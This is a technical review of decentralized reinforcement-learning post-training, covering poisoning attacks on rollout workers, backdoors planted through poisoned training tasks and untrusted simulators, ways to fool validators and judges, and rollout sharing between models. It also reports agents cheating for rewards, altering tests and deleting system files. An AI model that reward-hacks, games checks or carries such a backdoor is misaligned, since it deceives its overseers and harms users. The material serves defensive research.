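Blagoev and colleagues tried KL penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.1, which are 10 and 100 times INTELLECT-2's setting, but the penalty gave almost no protection and slowed honest learning. They also advise against removing rollouts with unusual rewards, because early in training the policy most needs to learn from its rare successes.

The probability check, which requires all participants to have the same model, rejected any rollout with a token outside that model's 50 most probable choices. It missed the false arithmetic, probably because the wrong digit was still among the 50. It also missed the long answers, which the trained model itself had generated.

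Blagoev and colleagues expect that public seeds and exactly reproducible arithmetic would let a validator catch every altered text. Token-DiFR offers an approximate version of this check for mixed hardware. However, changing one digit in a rollout of 30,000 tokens would hardly affect its average score, so the validator would also have to look for single tokens with unusually large deviations.

In the other defence, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model judged each rollout, and rejected rollouts got a reward of zero. Blagoev and colleagues also measured how often different judges accepted poisoned rollouts and how often they accepted good solutions from the original dataset.

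| Judge | Accepted false arithmetic | Accepted the irrelevant phrase | Accepted good solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, with written reasoning | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion parameters, verdict only | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion parameters, with written reasoning | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, with written reasoning | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The first judge is the one that protected the models during training, but it rejected a quarter of the good solutions. The largest judge often failed to detect the phrase, perhaps because it attended mainly to the mathematics. When the model in training served as its own judge, it learned to accept everything because it received no reward for correct verdicts.

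These results probably overstate the protection, because none of the attacks was designed to get past a defence. An attacker can write text to mislead the judge that checks it.

### Poisoned tasks

Checking rollouts doesn't help if the problems themselves are malicious. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as essentially robust to poisoned preference data, because its scores come from a program rather than outside preference labels. The paper assumes a trusted computing provider and treats untrusted rollout workers as a separate problem.

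*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the training tasks without changing the scoring program. Adding 200 poisoned tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 ordinary ones produced models that behaved normally until a hidden trigger appeared, then complied with many harmful requests. With the trigger, a 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers in 67.1% of cases, compared with 15.6% after training on clean mathematics tasks. Its mathematics score was almost the same either way (65.0 and 64.7), so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor.

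In a distributed run, such tasks could pass every check on the workers, because the right policy would generate the rollouts and the scoring program would correctly give them the rewards the tasks specify. Organisers therefore have to vet the pool of problems before assigning any. This is harder in the vertical setting, where participants choose their own problems.

### False scores

An operator paid for correct answers can earn more by marking wrong answers as correct. An operator who wants to damage the model can reverse the scores, which reverses every advantage in the group.

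Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how many wrong scores GRPO can tolerate. Let TPR be the share of correct rollouts that receive a reward of 1, and FPR the share of wrong rollouts that receive it. The average difference between the advantages of correct and wrong rollouts is

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the reported rewards. If a scorer accepts 90% of the correct rollouts and 20% of the wrong ones, J is 0.7. The policy improves while J is positive, stops improving when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative. In this model, random errors with a positive J slow learning without changing where it ends.

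Rad and colleagues confirmed the change at J = 0 by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial scoring errors. By the same formula, a judge that wrongly rejects a quarter of the correct rollouts and accepts no wrong ones would have a J of 0.75, so learning would be slower but still go in the right direction.

If liars supply a fraction m of all rollouts and reverse every score, J is 1 − 2m, so they would have to supply half the rollouts to stop the model from learning. A much smaller share can do damage if operators pick their own problems, because a liar can concentrate on one topic and make J negative there while the average over all topics hardly changes. Random assignment prevents this. An operator with 10% of the work gets about 10% of the problems on each topic, so J stays near 0.8 even if it lies about all of them.

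The validator can counter false rewards directly by recomputing the score. This takes very little compute for mathematics. For programming, the validator has to run the submitted code, which a stranger may have written, so it needs strong isolation. It should also calculate the advantages itself.

Jaghouar and colleagues describe a weaker check for INTELLECT-2, which required reported rewards and advantages to fall within fixed bounds. A false reward of 1 would pass, because 1 is a normal value. Their list of validator checks doesn't include recomputing the scores.

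A validator that recomputes a reward with the same scorer can confirm a wrong score. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that rule-based programs often reject correct mathematics answers written in an unexpected form, while language-model judges tend to accept wrong solutions. An operator who knows of such a weakness can submit rollouts that exploit it and still pass validation. A judge that samples its output may also give a different verdict when rerun, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the operator lied.

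Human preferences are even harder to verify, because there may be no single correct score. *Vision Paper* (2026), an overview of distributed post-training, compares a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions with an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. Both can produce the same gradients, and according to the paper, no existing method can tell them apart. The paper suggests comparing updates with those of a few trusted participants, which makes attacks harder but can filter out honest minority views.

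### Choosing which honest rollouts to submit

A worker can submit selectively without falsifying any text or scores. In the example, the worker generates eight rollouts honestly and withholds four of the six failures. The remaining group has two correct and two wrong rollouts, so the apparent success rate doubles from 25% to 50%. The mean reward and standard deviation are now both 0.5, which changes the advantage from +1.73 to +1 for correct rollouts and from −0.58 to −1 for wrong ones.

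If the worker picks the four failures at random, the damage is small. For a policy with only one right and one wrong answer, the average push towards the right answer is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the apparent success rate. This push rises from 0.43 to 0.50, so the update becomes slightly larger but keeps its direction.

Which failures a worker withholds matters more. If some failures contain one type of mistake and the rest another, a worker that withholds every example of the first type prevents the update from discouraging that mistake. Withholding successes can be even more effective on hard problems. If only one of 16 attempts succeeds, removing it leaves a group with equal scores and therefore no training signal.

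The attack on answer length in Blagoev and colleagues' experiments was also a form of selection. The malicious participant submitted real output from the trained model, choosing answers that were correct and long. Each rollout looked acceptable on its own, so neither defence stopped the attack.

Organisers can start by assigning problems instead of letting workers choose them. Jaghouar and colleagues introduced INTELLECT-2's prompt seed to stop workers from picking easy problems or ones they had already completed. A worker can't get new problems by skipping the ones it has, but it can wait for the next step. Someone with several registered addresses also gets several sets of problems to choose from, so the seed works best when new identities are expensive.

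A second rule is to accept only full groups. The trainer would then reject the group of four in the example, but the worker could generate extra attempts until it had eight that it liked. With a true success rate of 25%, getting four correct rollouts takes 16 attempts on average, twice as many as an honest worker would make. If the organisers pay the same for right and wrong answers, the extra attempts earn the worker nothing. A worker can still save money by abandoning long attempts and replacing them with short ones.

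The organisers can prevent such replacements by assigning a separate sampling seed to each of the eight attempts, which lets Token-DiFR detect a substitute. INTELLECT-2 used a seed to select the problems, but not to sample the tokens. If a rollout is missing, the organisers can generate it on a trusted machine with the same seed. Rounding differences may make the new text diverge from the original, but it is still a fair sample from the policy.

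Random assignment also makes workers statistically comparable. If the normal success rate is 25%, a worker that reports 50% over 100 independent rollouts is almost six standard errors too high. Detecting a shift of two percentage points at three standard errors takes about 4,200 independent rollouts, and more in practice because rollouts in a group share the same problem. This method can reveal large distortions from selection or false scores, but a careful operator can keep them too small to detect.

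### Long tasks and untrusted environments

In agentic tasks, some of the text comes from the environment, such as program output or the contents of a web page. TOPLOC can show that the policy processed this text, but not that the program or website returned it. A validator often can't repeat the task to check, because the website may have changed or the result may depend on timing.

An untrusted environment can influence training even when the rewards are correct. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious simulator plants a triggered behaviour in an agent without altering or seeing the rewards. The demonstration used a small robot rather than a language model, so it is evidence of the general risk but doesn't show how easily a reasoning model would learn such a behaviour.

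The organisers can avoid this risk by running the environments themselves and letting workers generate only the policy's text. The network delay is usually tolerable, since 50 actions with a delay of 0.1 seconds each add five seconds to a rollout. The expense of running the environments can be a much bigger problem. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on one of DeepSeek's models, training the model required millions of isolated environments at the same time.

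Crashes create another opportunity for selective submission. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Korean model with 250 billion parameters, recommends excluding rollouts that failed because of the infrastructure, since the policy didn't cause those failures. If more than half of a group remains, the system duplicates valid rollouts to restore the group to its original size. Otherwise, it discards the group.

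This is sensible on trusted machines, but a volunteer could report any unwanted rollout as a crash. In the group of eight, the volunteer could remove three failures this way and raise the apparent success rate to 40%. Reporting four crashes would delete the whole group.

DeepSeek treats a crash that the agent caused as a failed rollout. Its agents often tried to cheat to get rewards, and some deleted essential system files. Counting every crash as a failure would close the loophole for dishonest operators, but it would also penalise the policy for a volunteer's faulty hardware. Distinguishing crashes caused by the agent from those caused by hardware requires a log that the operator can't alter, which is another reason for the organisers to host the environments.

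### Losing long rollouts by accident

Honest workers can produce a biased sample too, because long rollouts are more likely to be interrupted. If a machine is interrupted at random once every four hours on average and loses its unfinished work, a six-minute rollout finishes 98% of the time and a two-hour rollout 61%. If the worker starts equal numbers of both, only 38% of the rollouts it submits will be long.

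Many systems have a similar bias even without interruptions, because they stop collecting rollouts once the batch is full. Hu and colleagues warn in their DORA paper that dropping unfinished rollouts distorts GRPO's advantages and removes some of the most useful reasoning. In their data, the longest 1% of answers were more than ten times as long as the median. On problems where the long attempts are mostly correct, the policy misses the solutions it most needs to learn from, but if they are mostly failures that never reach an answer, the problem looks easier than it is.

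Even a system that keeps every rollout has this problem at the start of a run, when the short ones arrive first. Solar Open 2's developers generate several batches of rollouts before the first update, sort them by length and draw each batch from the whole range of lengths. DeepSeek can discard some of the early short rollouts and limit how many tasks from each dataset run at once. *RollPacker* describes a method for synchronous training that postpones prompts with long answers and processes them together in separate rounds, so they still contribute to training.

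On volunteers' machines, regularly saving unfinished text reduces both this bias and wasted work. The organisers should also record every attempt when they assign it, so they can see when a rollout is missing. They can't tell from one missing rollout whether the operator withheld it or the machine failed, but in either case they can restore the sample by having another machine finish it.

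## Sharing rollouts among independently trained models

In the poisoning experiments by Blagoev and colleagues, participants each trained their own model and exchanged finished rollouts. In this arrangement, each participant publishes some of its rollouts as plain text, along with the problems and their correct answers, and updates its model with a mixture of its own rollouts and those of others. A 1,000-token rollout is about 4 kilobytes, so even a slow home connection is fast enough to share them.

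This produces one model per participant, and the models can differ in size and design. In federated averaging, participants also train separately, but they regularly average their weights, much as in DiLoCo, so they all need the same architecture. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's output, and normally only the student learns, whereas every model can be both teacher and student when participants share rollouts.

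The disadvantage is that every participant has to run a trainer. Training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 24 GB card can train a model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, although it could generate rollouts with one of 8 billion.

### How SAPO works

Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, introduced an algorithm called Swarm Sampling Policy Optimization (SAPO). They tested it on RL Swarm, a platform from Gensyn on which people train small models on their own hardware, including MacBooks. In every round, each participant:

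1. picks problems from its own collection and generates a group of answers to each;
2. publishes some of these groups, with the problem, the correct answer and instructions for checking it;
3. assembles a training set from I of its own groups and J groups that others have published;
4. scores all the rollouts with its own reward program;
5. updates its model with GRPO or a similar method.

When J = 0, participants borrow no rollouts and the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. Participants don't have to wait for each other, and each decides which groups to borrow. Contributors don't need to train a model, and Amico and colleagues point out that humans could write answers for the swarm. Local scoring doesn't stop a dishonest participant from publishing a wrong answer key or planting text.

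### The controlled experiment

Amico and colleagues trained eight copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on nine kinds of task from ReasoningGYM, a program that generates puzzles and checks the answers. Each model trained on eight groups of eight rollouts per round, for 2,000 rounds. Only the number of groups borrowed from the other models varied.

| Own groups | Borrowed groups | Rollouts each model generated per round | Average times the models borrowed each published group | Total reward |
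|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 562 |
| 6 | 2 | 48 | 0.33 | 854 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 1 | 1,093 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 3 | 946 |

The total adds up the rewards of all eight models over the whole run, so it reflects how quickly they learned as well as how good they became. An equal mix almost doubled the total, although each model generated only half as many rollouts as it would have alone.

Borrowing six groups out of eight gave a lower total, and rewards swung up and down as the models learned and then forgot. Amico and colleagues suggest that a model doing well can get worse by training on weaker models' answers, and that the shared pool deteriorates when everyone draws from it but contributes little. The borrowing rates fit the second explanation, because the eight models in that run relied on only 16 new groups per round.

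It is less clear how much of the gain came from sharing itself. The models borrowed only groups whose answers had different scores, but a model training alone used all its own groups, including uninformative ones whose answers all scored the same. Suppose a quarter of all groups contain both right and wrong answers. A model training alone on eight groups per round then gets two useful ones on average, while a model that borrows four of its eight gets five. A lone model could also replace its uninformative groups, as in dynamic sampling, but the experiment didn't include this comparison.

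Some of the gain may also have come from learning the answer format. Amico and colleagues dropped a separate reward for formatting because the expected format spread through the swarm almost immediately. The models training alone may have been a weak baseline, because the reported learning rate of 0.001 is 200 times the level above which Miahi and Belilovsky's runs became unstable.

### The open network test

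Thousands of volunteers then ran SAPO with different models and hardware. After each round, a participant could request a random ReasoningGYM question from a judge run by Gensyn, and the participant's model had one attempt to answer it. Amico and colleagues compared these results with those of the same models trained in isolation.

Qwen2.5-0.5B did significantly better in the swarm after about 175 rounds, while the stronger Qwen3-0.6B performed about the same with or without it. Participants in this test borrowed groups at random without discarding the uninformative ones, and Amico and colleagues suspect that better selection would help stronger models too. The result is consistent with the doubts about the controlled experiment, since one of the two models gained nothing without the filter.

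### Why another model's text is different

GRPO's probability ratio requires each token's probability under the weights that generated it. SAPO doesn't transmit these probabilities when a participant borrows a rollout from a different model. The participant re-encodes the text and uses its own probabilities in the denominator, as if it had generated the text itself. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) calls this a learner-snapshot denominator. Every ratio then starts at 1, even for a token that the learner would almost never choose. Clipping still limits how far one round can move that token's probability, but it doesn't correct for the text having come from another model.

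An analysis by Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, shows what bias this causes. They derived it for old rollouts, but the same algebra applies to borrowed ones. Let μ be the model that wrote the text, π the learner, p the share of μ's answers that are correct, and μ⁺ the distribution of those correct answers. Without clipping, and up to a weight for each problem, the average update increases

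$$p\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi) - \mathrm{KL}(\mu^{+} \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

The first term pushes the learner away from everything the other model tends to write, while the second pulls it towards the other model's correct answers. The first term's gradient is zero where μ and π are equal, so it affects the average update only when the learner trains on another model's text.

Most problems with sharing rollouts come from wrong answers. When a model learns from its own mistake, the mistake becomes less probable and soon stops appearing in its rollouts. But a partner model can keep sending the same mistake, and each time the learner lowers the mistake's probability further, even if it would never have made it. The freed probability goes to other tokens, which may be no better.

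Using the true ratio would remove the bias on average, but the two models' probabilities are usually too far apart for this to work in practice. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) measured the ratio per token, as a geometric mean over each answer. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it averaged 1.00002 on the model's own rollouts and 0.896 on those of a 4-billion-parameter partner. Over a 700-token answer, 0.896 per token multiplies to less than 10⁻³³, so an exact correction would give a typical borrowed answer practically no weight.

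Models from different families also split text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be compared token by token. Zhang and colleagues re-encode the text and compare averages over the whole answer. This works reasonably well because Qwen's and Llama's token counts differ by only about 4% on the same mathematics solutions.

### Uncorrected sharing fails in later tests

*F-TIS* (Blagoev, Ersoy and colleagues, 2026) tested SAPO's treatment of borrowed text on two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Both models learned school mathematics significantly worse together than alone. The result is notable because some of the researchers work at Gensyn, which developed SAPO.

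The remedy sends each token's probability along with the text, which doubles the data to 8 bytes per token, and caps the true ratio at 2. It also leaves wrong answers out of the update if they are too unlike the learner's own writing, but still counts them in the group's average. This exclusion alone brought performance close to that of solo training. With both changes, the models learned more slowly at first but ended at nearly the same level as models trained alone. Matching solo training is still useful if participants divide the problems among themselves, because each then generates fewer rollouts.

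On MATH-500, a harder test that the models hadn't trained on, the smaller model rose from 40.6% to 47.0%, while the larger one fell from 57.5% to 54.0%. In three of the six pairs, the weaker partner gained and the stronger one lost. Both models gained in two other pairs, and neither gained in the last. A 3-billion-parameter programming model gained the most, rising from 47.8% to 59.0% with a smaller partner. Because the test has only 500 problems, differences of three or four points could be due to chance.

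Zhang and colleagues compared sharing rollouts between models with giving each model more rollouts of its own. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, in percent. The models learned through GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses one importance ratio for the whole answer.

| Model | Partner | Alone, 8 rollouts per problem | Alone, 16 rollouts | Sharing without corrections, 8 own and 8 borrowed | Sharing with corrections, 8 own and 8 borrowed |
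|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.4 | 69.1 | 58.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | 79.9 | 79.9 | 69.1 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.7 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 57.8 | 57.5 | 52.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 57.5 | 52.6 | 59.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.1 | 33.4 | 29.4 | 39.0 |

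Sharing without corrections was worse than training alone in every case. It left the first two models below their starting scores of 63.5% and 78.9%. The corrected method adjusts each model's expected reward for the difference in ability, gives more weight to text from stronger partners, and reduces the weight of text to which the learner assigns low probability. It beat training alone by 3.6 points on average, although models training alone generated twice as many rollouts. Each model trains on 16 rollouts per problem either way, so sharing saves generation but not gradient computation.

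The comparison may overstate the benefit of sharing, because doubling the rollouts of a model training alone barely helped in these tests. *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026) reports a larger gain from extra solo rollouts, with one model's average score rising from 32.6% with 8 rollouts per problem to 35.7% with 32. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B alone with ordinary GRPO and reached 71.7%, which reduces the advantage of sharing for that model from 6.4 points to 3.8. In a test with three model families, sharing scored 1.6 to 1.9 points higher than training alone with triple the rollouts.

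The weaker model could also help the stronger one, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher success rate than the 4-billion-parameter one on 8.4% of the problems examined, although some of those differences could be due to chance. The smaller model also learned more when its partner continued to train (49.3%) than when the partner's weights were frozen (45.2%). However, the two models answered the same problems synchronously on one set of GPUs, which is much easier to coordinate than a swarm of machines run by strangers on different tasks.

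Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of sharing with equal compute. Models exchanged whole groups of rollouts, only the rollouts' rewards, or only correct answers to problems on which the learner had failed every attempt. The last option gave the best compromise between stability and new information in the settings they tested. It supplies a correct example where GRPO has no signal, and it never trains the learner to avoid another model's mistakes.

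### Recovering a training run from its text

GRPO may be a poor way to learn from rollouts that are old or come from another model, even if they contain everything a model needs. Sheng and colleagues tested this by saving every rollout from a complete training run and training a fresh copy of the starting model on them. The main run trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics for 1,000 RL steps, with 4,096 rollouts per step. It used MaxRL, a method related to GRPO that gives more weight to problems the policy rarely solves.

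The first experiment repeated the original updates with the saved rollouts and rewards. With exactly reproducible arithmetic, this would have produced the same model. In practice, small differences grew, and the copy's score on MATH-500 fell almost to zero by step 100. Capping the probability ratios delayed the collapse until about step 600.

They then trained the copy to predict the saved text, with one update per batch in the original order, ignoring the rewards and treating right and wrong answers alike. The copy still followed the original model's whole learning curve, with an average gap of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points on four benchmarks. Each batch sampled the original model's behavior at that point in the run. As that model improved, its text contained more correct answers, and the copy learned to produce them about as often.

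Training the copy on the batches in reverse order confirms this. Its MATH-500 score rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as the text came from earlier and weaker versions.

The last batch alone was often enough to bring the starting model close to the trained one. On a set of logic puzzles, the starting model was 71.9 points behind, averaged over different numbers of attempts. Repeated training on the last batch reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and training on the full archive reduced it to 0.3. On MATH-500, the last batch reduced the gap from 7.9 points to 0.7. With at most 6,144 tokens per text, the last mathematics batch takes up at most about 100 MB, while the model's weights take up 3.4 GB in BF16.

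The last batch alone was not always enough. SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model, was still 5.2 points behind after training on the last batch and needed the last 50 batches to get within 0.9 points. On a maze task, training on the last batch gave a success rate of 15.7% and training on the last ten gave 24.7%, compared with 25.2% for the original model. The largest language model tested had 4 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether so little text would be enough for a much larger one. The method also still requires the original run, which had to generate about 4.1 million rollouts to produce the 4,096 in its last batch.

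Text can also transfer gains from one model to another. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on the larger model's archive did about as well on two mathematics benchmarks as one distilled from the final model. Sheng and colleagues also trained one model on the last batches of two specialists. It scored 46.4% on mathematics and 68.3% on logic puzzles, compared with the specialists' 46.4% and 69.7% in their own subjects.

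In these experiments, the text contained most of the measurable learning. But a model trained to predict text copies the writer's failures as well as its successes, so a strong model in a swarm would have to select which rollouts to use from weaker ones. A weaker model, or an outsider who contributes nothing, could simply copy the strongest participant's latest rollouts.

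## Where gains in capability can be produced

Text from a strong model can spread its gains cheaply, but someone has to train the strong model first. The case that this no longer requires a large data centre rests on four premises:

1. Reinforcement learning adds large gains to a model that has finished pretraining.
2. Most of the work is rollout generation.
3. Scattered machines can generate the rollouts.
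4. Good enough pretrained models are free to download.

The conclusion follows only if all four are true of the same model, but much of the evidence comes from models of very different sizes.

### How much reinforcement learning adds

DeepSeek's jump from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME shows that the gains can be large. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how they grow with compute. They trained models on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 others from the same collection. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

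$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here R_C is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount of compute C, R_0 is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to a value they report for their best recipe, using twice C_mid gives 80% of the possible gain, three times gives 90%, and ten times gives 99%.

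The study's longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted performance in the second. AIME scores also rose, but the curve predicts performance only on problems like those in training.

The ceiling depends on the model. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts that uses 17 billion parameters per token, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Scout has about 109 billion parameters in total, so its BF16 weights would need seven 32 GB gaming cards. A small model chosen to fit volunteers' hardware therefore improves more slowly and has a lower ceiling.

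The best setting in these experiments let the trainer run up to eight steps ahead of the workers, so stale rollouts were not a serious obstacle. Numerical mismatch between the trainer and the workers mattered more. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's last layer in FP32 on both, their basic recipe's performance ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in their final recipe, but volunteers' mixed hardware could add mismatches that FP32 in the last layer doesn't remove.

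A good starting model is also essential. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares ways to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. At small budgets, starting reinforcement learning earlier didn't make up for the weaker pretrained model. The best share for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew.

### What developers spend on it

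DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues estimate at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI's rose similarly from Grok 3 to Grok 4. These multiples don't measure reinforcement learning's share of either company's total compute.

Beam's share of compute for reinforcement learning was far higher than DeepSeek's. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning used up to about 10,500 of the same GPUs for about four weeks, which is at most 7.1 million GPU-hours, or 2.2 times as many as pretraining. The ratio is lower if reinforcement learning used fewer GPUs for part of that time. It would be lower still if measured in arithmetic operations instead of GPU-hours, because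 decoding leaves arithmetic units idle.

Reflection found "no sign of a plateau" as it increased this compute. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, Beam's success rate rose from 35% to 41% over the last fifth of the run. The developers also added harder programming tasks during that time, so extra compute may not be the only cause.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) calculates how best to divide a compute budget among pretraining, supervised training on written solutions, and reinforcement learning. Pretraining gets the largest share, while the best share for reinforcement learning rises and then falls as the total budget grows. Someone who downloads a pretrained model can use the whole budget for the later stages. But when the budget is small, supervised training alone does better than reinforcement learning alone. A small project might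 therefore gain more by training on a stronger model's answers than by generating its own rollouts.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They often test this with pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

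$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that it can raise pass@1 but lower pass@N for large N, which suggests that the model mostly repeats solutions it could already find and loses some of the rarer ones. Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training can widen the range of problems a model solves.

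Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@N. Suppose the base model solves one of two problems half the time and the other once in 200 attempts. Its average pass@1 is about 25%, and its average pass@1024 is almost 100%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% but reduces it to zero on the second, average pass@1 rises to 45% and average pass@1024 falls to 50%.

Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics. Most often, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose while pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, which the base Qwen model rarely solved, both measures rose, pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

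The Qwen model also used fewer approaches per question after training. In 16 answers to each of 240 questions, the average number of different approaches fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, every base answer compared all the pairs of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. The base model may still have been capable of these approaches, because one it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

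Greater reliability can be as valuable as a new ability. A model that solves a task nine times out of ten can do useful work, while one that solves it once in a thousand attempts is of little use if nobody can tell which attempt is right. The dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities matters more for how far outsiders can improve a model. If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what the base model can already do, their results depend heavily on which models other companies release.

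### Matching the model to the machines

Beam's run supports the premise that generation uses most of the hardware. It used 3.9 to 5.4 inference GPUs for every training GPU, so about 80% to 84% of its GPUs generated rollouts.

Open-weight models, which are free to download, are also nearly as capable as the best models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated in May 2026 that they lagged the frontier by about four months. That lag could grow if their developers stopped publishing new weights, though anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep training it.

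The strongest open models are too large for the scattered machines that have generated rollouts so far. The largest model tested on such machines had 32 billion parameters, while Beam has 501 billion. The four premises therefore all hold for small and medium-sized models, but nobody has shown that they all hold for the largest.

For a small model, even a long run looks affordable. Khatri and colleagues used Nvidia GB200s for their 100,000-hour run. A project repeating it could generate the rollouts on RTX 5090s instead. By the memory-bandwidth formula given earlier, a GB200 generates about eight times as fast as an RTX 5090 with an 8-billion-parameter model. If generation took four fifths of the original GPU-hours, as in Beam's run, the rollouts would take about 660,000 hours on RTX 5090s, or four weeks on 1,000 cards. This would cost about $230,000 at ECHO-2's rental price. The trainer would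 need about 30 GB200s for the same four weeks. Interruptions, discarded rollouts and weight downloads would add to these figures.

### What else a run needs

Volunteers' machines can generate rollouts, but a trainer is still needed. Beam's trainer had up to 1,920 GPUs in racks with very fast internal links, so it would have needed a substantial data centre even if every rollout had been generated elsewhere. Smaller models need much less, and grail trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on a single B200. Splitting the trainer over several sites could also reduce the need for a large data centre. Miahi and Belilovsky believe their PULSELoCo experiments are the first to show that DiLoCo-style reinforcement learning works for language models, but they ran the experiments only on GPUs in one machine.

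Good tasks may be scarcer than GPUs. Reflection collected several million tasks with automatic checks and kept nearly one million. It found tasks from commercial suppliers good but expensive, and rejected the open-source terminal tasks it examined as too low in quality. Even when a task's test works, the policy may pass it without solving the task, by altering the test or writing the expected output into its code. Reflection therefore used a separate judge model to review rollouts that had passed, and updated the judge's instructions as new exploits appeared.

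A shortage of good tasks is a bigger obstacle for a general-purpose agent than for a mathematics model, because a project in a single field needs fewer tasks. The 100,000-hour mathematics run went through the same 52,000 problems repeatedly. For software engineering, Reflection drew partly on seven public collections and used AI agents to turn changes in public code into new tasks. Others could copy this method, although checking the tasks takes expertise and more computing.

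Agentic tasks also need sandboxes, isolated environments where the policy runs commands. Beam's training had up to 110,000 rollouts in progress at once, with sandboxes in more than 20 clusters across two cloud providers and four regions. The sandboxes therefore don't have to be near the GPUs, but an organiser still has to pay for them and keep them running.

Agentic rollouts can be long, and each action depends on the files and programs left by earlier ones. An interruption can therefore destroy the task's state as well as the unfinished text. Only about 2% of Beam's rollouts took more than an hour, but the same work would take longer on slower machines. If the organisers host the sandbox, its files survive when a worker disconnects, and another worker can continue from the saved text.

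If a rollout moved to another volunteer's machine between turns, the new worker would have to rebuild the KV cache. Beam's workers kept each rollout on the same GPU between turns and had cache-hit rates above 94%, yet for much of the run they still processed more new input than they generated output. Frequent moves between machines would add to the input they have to process.

Memory is also a limit. Reflection allowed up to 256,000 tokens of output when it tested Beam. Even Qwen3.8-27B, which has an unusually small cache, would need 17 GB of cache for a rollout of that length, plus 27 GB for FP8 weights. That exceeds the memory of a 32 GB card, so the longest agentic tasks need larger cards or several cards per copy of the model.

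Large developers can use scattered machines too. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that these companies can quickly adopt any useful advance in decentralised methods and will probably keep their lead. They note that GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were already trained across several data centres. This is a good reason to doubt that outsiders will catch up, but outsiders can still make large gains. Their models can become capable of new tasks even if they remain just as far behind the leading models.

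### How much compute a network could gather

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) identifies Templar as the largest active network for training over the internet. In December 2025, Templar performed about 9 × 10^17 operations per second, roughly 300 times fewer than a frontier data centre. Compute used in decentralized training projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralized projects would catch up in about five and a half years.

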